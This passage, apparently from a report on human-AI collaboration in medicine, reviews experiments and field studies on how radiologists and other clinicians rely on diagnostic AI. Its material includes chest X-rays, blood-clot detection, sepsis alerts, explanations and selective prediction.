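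For someone who reasons correctly, b and d are both 1 and s is her own reading, so she counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what she already knows. The formula allows for two errors. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, so she gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own. In signal dependence neglect, she leaves s empty and treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both come from the same image.

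To estimate the weights, the team needed to know how much the AI's prediction added to each reading. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's answer from the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided estimates. They then compared three versions of the formula, one in which radiologists ignore the overlap and two in which they allow for it. The first fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.25 against 29.27 and 32.22 for the others. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The team preregistered the experiment but not this part of the analysis.

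### A worked example

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. The radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts this patient's chance at 30%, and the AI puts it at 70%. In odds, these figures are 1/9, 3/7 and 7/3. The AI's prediction raises the odds from 1/9 to 7/3, which is a factor of 21. If it were independent of her own reading, she should multiply her odds by that factor:

3/7 × 21 = 9, or a probability of 90%

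The result is higher than either estimate because both are well above 10% and would count as separate evidence for the disease. If she gives the AI's evidence half its weight in log-odds, the factor shrinks from 21 to its square root, about 4.6. Her odds become 1.96, a probability of about 66%. With the weights estimated from the experiment, 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for herself, her probability would be about 51%.

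But the two readings are not independent. Her own reading raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. Suppose she raised them because of a faint shadow, and the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow plus a change in texture that she missed. Her estimate already includes the factor of 3.9 from the shadow, so the AI's factor of 21 adds only 21 / 3.9, or about 5.4. The correct odds are then 3/7 × 5.4, or about 2.33, which is a probability of 70%. If only half of her evidence overlaps with the AI's, again in log-odds, the correct probability is 82%.

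Suppose instead that she has noticed everything the AI's prediction reflects, and has also read in the clinical history that the shadow is an old scar. She then learns nothing new from the prediction and should stay at 30%.

| How the radiologist combines 30% and 70% | Result |
|---|---|
| Treats them as independent, full weight on both | 90% |
| Treats them as independent, half weight on the AI | 66% |
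| Treats them as independent, weights from the experiment | 51% |
| Correct, if half of her evidence is shared | 82% |
| Correct, if the AI's prediction reflects all of her evidence | 70% |
| Correct, if her reading reflects all of the AI's evidence | 30% |

A radiologist who ends at 51% has moved too little for two of the three possible right answers and too far for the third. So she can give the AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it. When the right answer is 30%, a rise to 51% may also change what she does. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the participants' recommendations that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition, which means recommending follow-up once the probability exceeds about a third.

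Similarly, when the AI in the experiment gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The team also sorted all the readings by what the theory predicted. In the 25% of readings where even a radiologist who ignored the overlap should benefit, AI predictions moved estimates 9.5 points closer to the panel. In the 22% where ignoring the overlap should push estimates in the wrong direction, AI predictions moved them 4.2 points further away. In the remaining 52%, where the theory makes no clear prediction, they moved estimates 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their share of the readings, the three effects almost cancel out, which fits the average effect of about zero.

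### How firm the estimates are

The size of the automation neglect depends on how one interprets the radiologists' stated probabilities. When they say 30%, the panel may find the condition in more or fewer than 30% of such cases. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each stated probability with how often the panel found the condition in cases given that probability. The weight on the AI then rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading fell to 0.64. Both are below 1, so radiologists still underused the AI's evidence, but they also underused their own by nearly as much. The version of the formula that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

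The researchers also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well but misunderstood the tool. For example, they may have taken its percentages literally. In the first design, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, while the panel found the two conditions in about 15% of cases. A radiologist who saw a prediction of 30% might therefore have taken an ordinary result as a warning. Opacity may have contributed to the other error. Participants knew that the AI used the same image, but they could not see which parts of it had produced the prediction, so they had no good way to tell how much of the AI's evidence they had already counted.

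Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, question the formula. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI's prediction of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". Participants hardly changed their estimates when the prediction confirmed a strong view, and changed them most when it contradicted one. The formula predicts roughly the opposite. If evidence triples the odds, someone whose estimate is 50% should move to 75%, but someone whose estimate is 2% should move only to about 6%. Two rival formulas, in which people shift part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the AI, predicted the answers better. The patterns were the same whether or not participants were given details of the AI's accuracy.

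These were lay people who saw only a verdict, while the radiologists saw a percentage, so the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 may still describe the radiologists reasonably well. Kovach and colleagues note that the formula outperformed 11 other models on the radiologists' data in the first version of the radiology paper, though apparently neither of the two rivals was among them. The average effects and the harm from middling predictions do not depend on either formula, because the radiology researchers measured them directly.

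### Neglect without a lawsuit

No patient could sue over these readings. Participants knew that the patients were historical cases and had been told in the consent form that the study carried no foreseeable risks. Liability for these readings therefore cannot explain why they gave the AI so little weight. Anyone who attributes under-reliance only to the threat of lawsuits has to explain why it also occurs without that threat.

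Simple fear of liability doesn't explain this neglect either. In the cost model set out earlier, fear of blame changes how probable a disease must be before a doctor acts, but not how probable she thinks it is. The experiment recorded the two separately, and radiologists gave the AI too little weight when they estimated the probabilities. Malpractice law may partly explain the median radiologist's greater concern about missed conditions, but that concern is separate from the low weight on the AI.

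Participants may still have followed habits they formed under liability. A radiologist who has signed reports for 20 years, and might have to defend any of them in court, may have learned to put her own reading first and may not drop this habit for an experiment. The interface resembled the one participants normally used, and the instructions asked them to recommend follow-up "according to the clinical standard of care". Participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read these X-rays for real patients, which suggests that they worked much as they usually do.

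Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists raise their estimates when the AI's probability is higher than theirs but refuse to lower them when it is lower, as they might if liability made them reluctant to rule anything out. On average, radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, and a model based on the one-way rule fitted worse than the chosen formula. These results make a strict refusal to dismiss findings unlikely, but they do not exclude a general habit of discounting other opinions.

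Comparing countries with different malpractice laws might help separate habit from other causes. The VinMec radiologists moved towards the AI about as much as the others did. But according to the paper, all participants routinely diagnose American patients, so this similarity is weak evidence about the effect of legal background.

Some participants also had a chance of a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy. AI predictions moved their estimates 5.4 points closer to the AI's, compared with 3.3 points for those without a bonus. The effects of the bonus were not statistically significant when the team tested them together, and the bonus did not make participants' use of the AI more accurate. The difference could still mean that even small personal stakes affect reliance.

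### Who benefits from the AI

The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. With AI predictions, 48% of them became more accurate on the two main findings. Feiyang Yu, Moehring and colleagues analysed the experiment's data in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 and found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. It would therefore be a mistake for a hospital to give the tool only to juniors, or only to the weakest readers, on the assumption that they have the most to gain.

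The readings are now public as a dataset called Collab-CXR, which lets other researchers look for better predictors. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin's 2026 re-analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because a radiologist who overestimates her accuracy will keep her own answer when she should defer to the AI. A hospital could test radiologists' self-assessment by asking how often they expect to be right and comparing that with how often they are, but nobody has yet shown that correcting it would improve their use of the tool.

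### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine their own readings with the AI's so poorly, hospitals could stop asking them to. In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed dividing cases between AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what such a division might achieve. They used a rule that assigns each X-ray, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The rule minimises the harm from wrong decisions plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which the team set at $10 a case.

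The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much harm a missed condition causes. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest harmful errors also saves $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case compared with having her read everything alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, then at $10,000 a miss they would read about four in five cases with the AI's help, and the AI would decide the rest.

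The calculation deals with one condition at a time, but the AI may give a single X-ray a probability near zero for fluid in the lungs and a middling one for an enlarged heart. A radiologist would then have to look at the image anyway, and much of the saving would disappear. The AI also made too few predictions above 80% to compare it with radiologists on those cases, so the experiment is of little help in deciding when the AI alone should diagnose a disease.

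The case for having the AI read X-rays alone also depends on the panel's standard. The AI beat most radiologists by that standard, but it was about average when measured against the participants' pooled judgement. Nor does the AI use the clinical history, which improved the radiologists' readings.

Radiologists may also change their behaviour once a hospital divides the work between them and the AI. If the AI handles all the X-rays with predictions near zero, a radiologist who receives one knows that the AI did not rate it clearly normal, even without seeing the prediction. She might then look harder, or suspect disease too readily. The experiment could not measure this effect because it did not assign cases based on the AI's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the question to future work.

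The researchers also note that full automation faces considerable legal and regulatory challenges, and that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor. If the AI decides a case alone, no doctor has read the image, so someone else would have to answer for a missed cancer.

Hospitals could instead keep radiologists involved and change what they see. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that decides for each case whether to consult a person, how to show her the AI's output, and how to combine her answer with the AI's. In the last step, software weighs the two answers, a task the radiologists in the experiment did badly. The researchers tested the method partly on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, and in all their tests it matched or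 outperformed the alternatives they tried. But a radiologist who knows that a formula will adjust her answer might exaggerate it to compensate, and researchers can't tell from recorded data whether she would.

Training might also help. Participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's predictions but received no feedback on their own readings during the experiment. A radiologist who uses the same tool for a year and finds out which of its warnings were right might learn how much to rely on it.

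## A blood-clot detection tool in its first two years of use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists' responses to one tool changed over years of everyday work. It covers 389 radiologists at a large American health system before and after the health system installed the tool, which detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs.

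Clots of this kind kill more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. When doctors suspect a clot, they order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels show up bright white. The radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark patches where a clot keeps the dye out.

The tool is a neural network trained on more than 15,000 such scans, and American regulators have cleared it for clinical use. It classifies each scan as positive or negative. A positive scan moves to the top of the radiologist's list and triggers an orange alert, with a preview of the most relevant image and a heat map over the suspicious area. A negative scan keeps its place in the list and gets a grey mark. The radiologist can therefore see where the tool found a clot and check that spot on the scan herself, but the tool doesn't show why it classified the area as a clot.

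### Before and after the rollout

The study covers 117,063 scans from eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The three largest sites started using the tool in August and September 2019, and the other five joined between July 2020 and July 2022. This staggered rollout can help isolate the tool's effect. If one hospital has the tool in early 2020 and another does not, researchers can compare how much each has changed since 2018. Anything that affected both hospitals equally, such as a general rise in the number of scans, cancels out.

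Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Their January 2026 paper compares averages before and after each site's start date, so the results mix the tool's effect with any other changes over the same years. Those changes include the pandemic and a rise from 56% to 75% in the share of scans from emergency departments.

The paper reports that scan volume rose by 16% while speed held steady and mortality was roughly unchanged. All three claims need qualifying. The 16% compares 54,150 scans before the tool with 62,915 after it, but the first period was several years longer, so the yearly increase was much larger. The average radiologist's monthly count rose from 5.3 scans to 10.4, which the paper says may partly reflect staffing changes. The paper measures speed as the time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis, which rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. That time includes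 any wait for the scanner, so it doesn't show how long radiologists spent looking at the images.

The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, an increase of more than five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share who died within a year hardly changed. The later patients may have been sicker, so the tool may not have caused the rise, but these figures don't rule out that it did harm.

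Michelle Li of Yale University also found no gain in speed in a smaller before-and-after comparison of 484 emergency patients with serious clots, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April 2026. Radiologists' reports took just over an hour before and after the hospital introduced AI, and patients did not get treatment significantly sooner.

### What 84% and 97% agreement mean

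To measure agreement, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared the tool's yes or no with the diagnosis in the radiologist's signed report, which they extracted with software. They had both for 53,880 scans. On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the tool flagged and found none in 97% of the scans it did not flag. These averages give every radiologist equal weight. Counted by scan, the results per 1,000 were:

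| | Tool flagged a clot | Tool flagged none |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 89 | 16 |
| Radiologist found none | 17 | 878 |

Agreement on negatives is high mainly because about nine in ten scans show no clot. A radiologist who reported every scan as clear would agree with 100% of the tool's negatives. One who diagnosed clots in 105 of 1,000 scans at random would agree with about 90% of the negatives but only about 10% of the flags. The 84% agreement on flags is therefore far more informative than the 97% agreement on negatives.

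In the paper's table, radiologists went against the tool about equally often whether it had flagged a clot or not. They rejected 17 of its 106 flags and diagnosed a clot in 16 of its 894 negatives. The paper concludes that they accept the tool's negatives more readily than its positives, but the rates of disagreement differ because there were far more negatives than flags.

Agreement also does not prove reliance, since a skilled radiologist who ignored the alerts would still usually agree with an accurate tool. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before nearly every alert arrived, so she may have begun to form her own opinion. She did not record it, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Running the tool on the scans from before 2019 would give a useful baseline by showing how often it agrees with radiologists who had never seen its output.

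### Fewer rejected flags

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Throughout, they diagnosed clots that the tool had not flagged at a rate of 2% to 3%.

Radiologists seem to have under-relied on the tool at first. They may have come to rely on it more as they got used to it, but turnover could also explain the change. On average, each radiologist appears in the data for a total of only 1.7 years after the rollout, so sceptics may have left, or new colleagues who were already used to such tools may have arrived.

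The tool may also have changed. Its maker improved the interface during these years, though according to the paper the core function stayed the same. If the tool flagged 107 of every 1,000 scans throughout, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should have produced about 19 extra clot diagnoses per 1,000 scans. The paper reports no visible change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot, but that share moved between 7% and 14% from month to month, so an increase of about two percentage points could be hard to see. There may also have been no increase because the tool gave fewer false alarms over time. Radiologists could then have rejected fewer flags without changing how they judged them.

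Radiologists at University Hospital Salzburg also became more comfortable with a clot-detection tool. Abed, Hergan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, surveyed them twice, six months apart. The share who said the tool made them feel more secure in their reports rose from 46% to 78%, but 24 people answered the first survey and only nine the second. The share who would rather have another junior doctor for the same money also rose, from 71% to 89%. The tool seemed to improve too, failing to process 22% of scans in the first check and 13% in the second.

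### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists in the American study rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ranked the radiologists by rejection rate each year. The rate at the 95th percentile was about 65% at the start, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The median fell from about 20% to zero.

Part of this spread is probably chance. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans after the rollout read 300 in total. At the average rate, about 32 of those scans would have been flagged, less than one per radiologist. A radiologist who saw two flags in a year and rejected one has a rejection rate of 50%. The late rise at the 95th percentile may therefore be weak evidence about radiologists who use the tool every day.

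Experience made no clear difference to how often people rejected the tool's flags. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but this difference was barely statistically significant and may be due to chance, since the paper also tested several other characteristics.

The software also logged whether a radiologist opened the preview, by moving the cursor over it, before signing the report. Radiologists who opened it for about 26% of alerts accepted the most flags, at 91%. Those who opened it for 8% and those who opened it for 45% both accepted about 81%. The paper suggests that the 8% group passed over the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the 45% group examined them and found reasons to reject some. That would resemble the breast and chest departments at Urbanside. But even the 45% group left more than half of the previews unopened, so adding a heat map to make a tool less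 opaque does not ensure that doctors will look at it. They may also have found the clot on the scan without needing the preview.

### What the follow-up scans can prove

Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days, which gives some evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. In one group, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan but the AI had not. On the second scan, both found no clot in 54% of these patients, only the radiologist found one in 31%, and both found one in 15%. Judging by the percentages, this group contained only about 48 patients.

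A clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, because blood-thinning treatment can clear a real clot within 30 days. Even among returning patients in whom the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot, both found one again in only 36%. The 54% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of these diagnoses that were wrong.

Even fewer patients, about 26, had a second scan after a radiologist rejected the tool's flag. The tool and the second radiologist both found no clot in 65% of them, and both found one in 31%. Those later clots may have been missed the first time or may have formed since. Patients were also rescanned only when a doctor had a reason to order it, and the second radiologist could read the first report, so these scans cannot give an error rate for all the overrides.

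### Better calibration or mere compliance

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main readings of the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking and deferred to the tool. The rejection rate alone cannot separate the two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tool raises 100 flags a year and 85 of them are real clots:

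| | Real clots rejected | False flags accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 30 flags rejected | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Second year, better calibration, 12 rejected | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second year, mere compliance, 12 rejected | 10 | 13 | 23 |

In the third row, the radiologist rejects 12 flags regardless of whether they are right. She agrees with the tool much more than before and makes slightly more mistakes.

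To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many rejected flags were real clots and how many accepted flags were false in each year. The best source would be experts who re-read both kinds of scan without knowing what the tool or the first radiologist had concluded. The January paper has no such review. The team holds records of deaths, treatment and complications, but the paper doesn't break them down by accepted and rejected flags. Death rates alone wouldn't show which flags were correct, since a patient with a false flag may be very ill with something else.

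The paper also suggests that institutions may encourage radiologists to agree with the tool, to reduce missed diagnoses and potential lawsuits. Experiments described later suggest that jurors may hold a rejected flag against the doctor, and in the cost model set out earlier, that prospect pushes her towards following the tool. But malpractice law probably changed little between the first and second years, so a constant fear of lawsuits cannot by itself explain why rejections fell by more than half. Doctors might have become more aware of the risk as they got to know the tool.

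### Expert review of disagreements

Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, had chest specialists review the cases where its radiologists and the tool disagreed. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports the results from 32,501 scans over 18 months. The specialists sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where the radiologist had rejected a flag, and in 89.8% of those where the radiologist had found a clot that the tool missed. By this standard, most overrides were correct, and pushing radiologists to reject fewer flags might have made diagnosis worse.

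An earlier analysis of the same number of scans was less favourable to radiologists. According to Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, the team told a conference in December 2024 that the tool was right about 37% of the flags radiologists had rejected, compared with 14.4% in the later account. Neither article explains the change. The specialists also reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed any false flags that radiologists accepted.

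Northwell corrected patients' reports where necessary, and its researchers recommended using such reviews for continuing education. That could give radiologists the feedback they need to learn which flags to reject. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe no similar system at their hospitals, where a radiologist would have had to follow up her own cases to get that feedback.

### Alerts that lose their audience

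Experience with a tool can also reduce reliance on it. Hospital software has long warned doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Workload and repeated exposure contribute to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because there are so many.

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how hard such behaviour is to judge. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In a test on 38,455 hospital stays described in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a widely used commercial sepsis model caught a third of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated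 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the share of correct alerts was still low in an updated model, even with repeat alerts silenced for eight hours. Staff who ignore most of these alerts may have calibrated their trust fairly well.

Johns Hopkins University developed the sepsis warning system TREWS with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, so patients whose alerts were confirmed early may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, gives firmer evidence that staff act on such alerts. In the alert group, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about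 60% under usual care.

Clinicians get less feedback from a sepsis alert than from a clot flag. A radiologist can check a flag immediately by looking at the marked vessel. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the doctor cannot tell whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the alert was false.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who did get feedback on every visit, from the tool itself. AI Consult rated their decisions green, yellow or red, and they could then revise them. Among clinicians who saw the ratings, the share of visits with a red first rating fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those who did not. The clinicians who saw the ratings seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. However, this measure relies on the tool's own ratings,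 so they could also have lowered the share by learning which decisions avoid a red rating.

Their responses to the remaining warnings diverged. Clinicians who resolved the most red ratings cut the share of visits they left in red from 20% to zero. Those who resolved the fewest began leaving more visits in red again towards the end, which the researchers interpret as a sign of general disengagement.

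## Experiments that gave clinicians explanations of the AI's output

Developers can make a tool less opaque by attaching a reason to each output, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a sentence about the edges of a mole. They can also attach a confidence level to each output, or publish error rates for the tool as a whole. A professional can use error rates to judge how often to follow the tool, but not in which cases. A reason or a confidence level might help her decide about a particular patient, so that she accepts more of the tool's correct output without accepting more of its mistakes.

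### Agreeing more or choosing better

In the opening example, the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and the professional is right in the other 80. Suppose she follows the AI in 30% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, and then starts getting an explanation with each output. The explanation could help her in two ways.

| | Follows when AI is right (of 180) | Follows when AI is wrong (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
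|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 | 24 | 830 |
| Explanation makes her agree more | 108 | 48 | 860 |
| Explanation helps her tell right from wrong | 70 | 8 | 862 |

If an explanation only makes a clinician agree with the AI more, she follows its advice twice as often, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the explanation helps her tell right advice from wrong advice, she still follows the AI in only 78 cases but chooses them better. Her overall accuracy is almost the same either way, so researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong output.

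The difference between agreeing with the AI more often and choosing better between its answer and one's own matters when the tool performs worse than expected. At the hospital described earlier, only the AI is right in 150 cases and only the professional is right in 200. Agreeing with the AI more often would reduce her correct decisions from 785 to 770, while choosing better would raise them to about 838.

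Some experiments cannot show whether explanations improve clinicians' judgment or just make them agree with the tool more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared giving clinicians explanations with giving them figures for the tool's overall performance. All the tool's advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more would look like an improvement. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing wrong advice too.

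### Heat maps and biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect against AI errors. Regulatory guidance had already called for explanations as a safeguard. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were as causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

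Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

The biased model was slightly less harmful when clinicians saw explanations. It should have been more harmful if the explanations had only made clinicians agree with it more. But the difference of 2.3 points could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment gives no good evidence that the explanations helped clinicians recognise bad output, although it does not rule out a modest benefit.

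Specialists have also gained little from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with a heat map added. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

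In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first alone, then with the AI's predictions, then with both predictions and explanations. The explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the tool and confidence in their diagnoses, but neither measures how much they relied on it.

### Hiding doubtful predictions

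Software can also withhold the predictions that are most likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Whether a prediction is shown gives doctors a crude indication of its reliability. Many evaluations have calculated the benefit of this approach using decisions that doctors and AI made separately. They assume that doctors who know a prediction has been withheld will decide as they would without AI.

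*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. Patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, which are treated with antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was unreliable. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

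The results below cover only the conditions with unreliable predictions.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. According to the paper, leaving acute respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

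Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, but they may not have remembered or fully believed it. The visible predictions may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, a doctor may treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia.

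The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools at work, but only two points higher among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance.

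In the opening example, perfect selective prediction would hide the AI's output in all 100 cases where it is wrong. The professional could then follow every visible output and keep her own answer in the rest, for 980 correct decisions. If her accuracy on the hidden cases fell by seven points, as it did in the experiment, she would make 973 correct decisions, still far more than 830. The drop in the experiment was not statistically significant. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the correct diagnoses, so real software would hide the wrong ones less accurately.

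The finding is also relevant to the proposal to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, which depends on radiologists reading normally when they see no prediction. According to Jabbour and colleagues, an earlier experiment on a conservation task found that deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so they had no partial answer to distract them.

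### Primary care doctors, students and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment, which compared how 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors assessed photographs of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant saw 12 photographs and one of four kinds of AI output: a prediction with a confidence level, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

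The lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. On average, it raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the output.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
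| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations gave the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would do worse than showing the AI's confidence level once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Lay people mainly agreed with the AI more, even when dermatologists had rated the written explanation as poor. In one case, the AI wrongly labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation was partly that the mole's two halves did not match.

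The doctors had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses, and their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. With AI, one of their choices was right in about 60% of cases, while the AI's prediction was right in about 79%. Many doctors therefore seem to have under-relied on the AI, perhaps by listing its answer second or third or leaving it out.

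There is no sign that written explanations led doctors to use more of the AI's correct answers. The doctors' first choices improved by 25.8 points when they saw the prediction with its confidence level, and by 17.7 points when they saw it with a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40 doctors saw each version, so the written explanations may not have made things worse. The experiment also can't show whether the confidence level helped, because no doctor saw the prediction alone.

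Wrong output hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the doctors' accuracy was already too low for wrong output to reduce it much, and doctors who ignored the AI altogether would also appear resilient.

The paper's measure of deference has a similar weakness. It counts people as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. A doctor of average unaided accuracy who never looked at the AI would get two cases wrong about 78% of the time, and could be counted as deferential if the AI failed on those two. This may also help explain why people classed as deferential were less accurate without AI. Comparing the doctors with the 320 medical students who did the same task provides better evidence for the effect of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

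Orson Xu, who led the study, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows. Xu thinks less experienced users may take the explanation as a reason to believe the answer. The doctors' confidence ratings fit the idea that experts check, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can better judge when she is right can refer the cases she is unsure about to a dermatologist, even if her own diagnoses are no better.

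### Seeing the AI's answer first

The experiment also varied whether people saw the AI's output before or after forming their own opinion, which made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first. This is a difference of only three or four people, because the 153 doctors were spread over eight conditions.

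Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that making users give their own diagnosis first might be more effective. This may protect them from wrong output but could also make under-reliance worse. Research cited in a later radiology experiment found that suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. The better order therefore depends on whether a hospital's doctors more often ignore good advice or accept bad advice.

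### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

That radiology experiment gives the best recent result in favour of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

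Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the model's diagnosis alone. The paper attributes this to radiologists using the reasoning to judge whether the output was correct, but its figures on how often their diagnoses matched the model's only partly support that interpretation.

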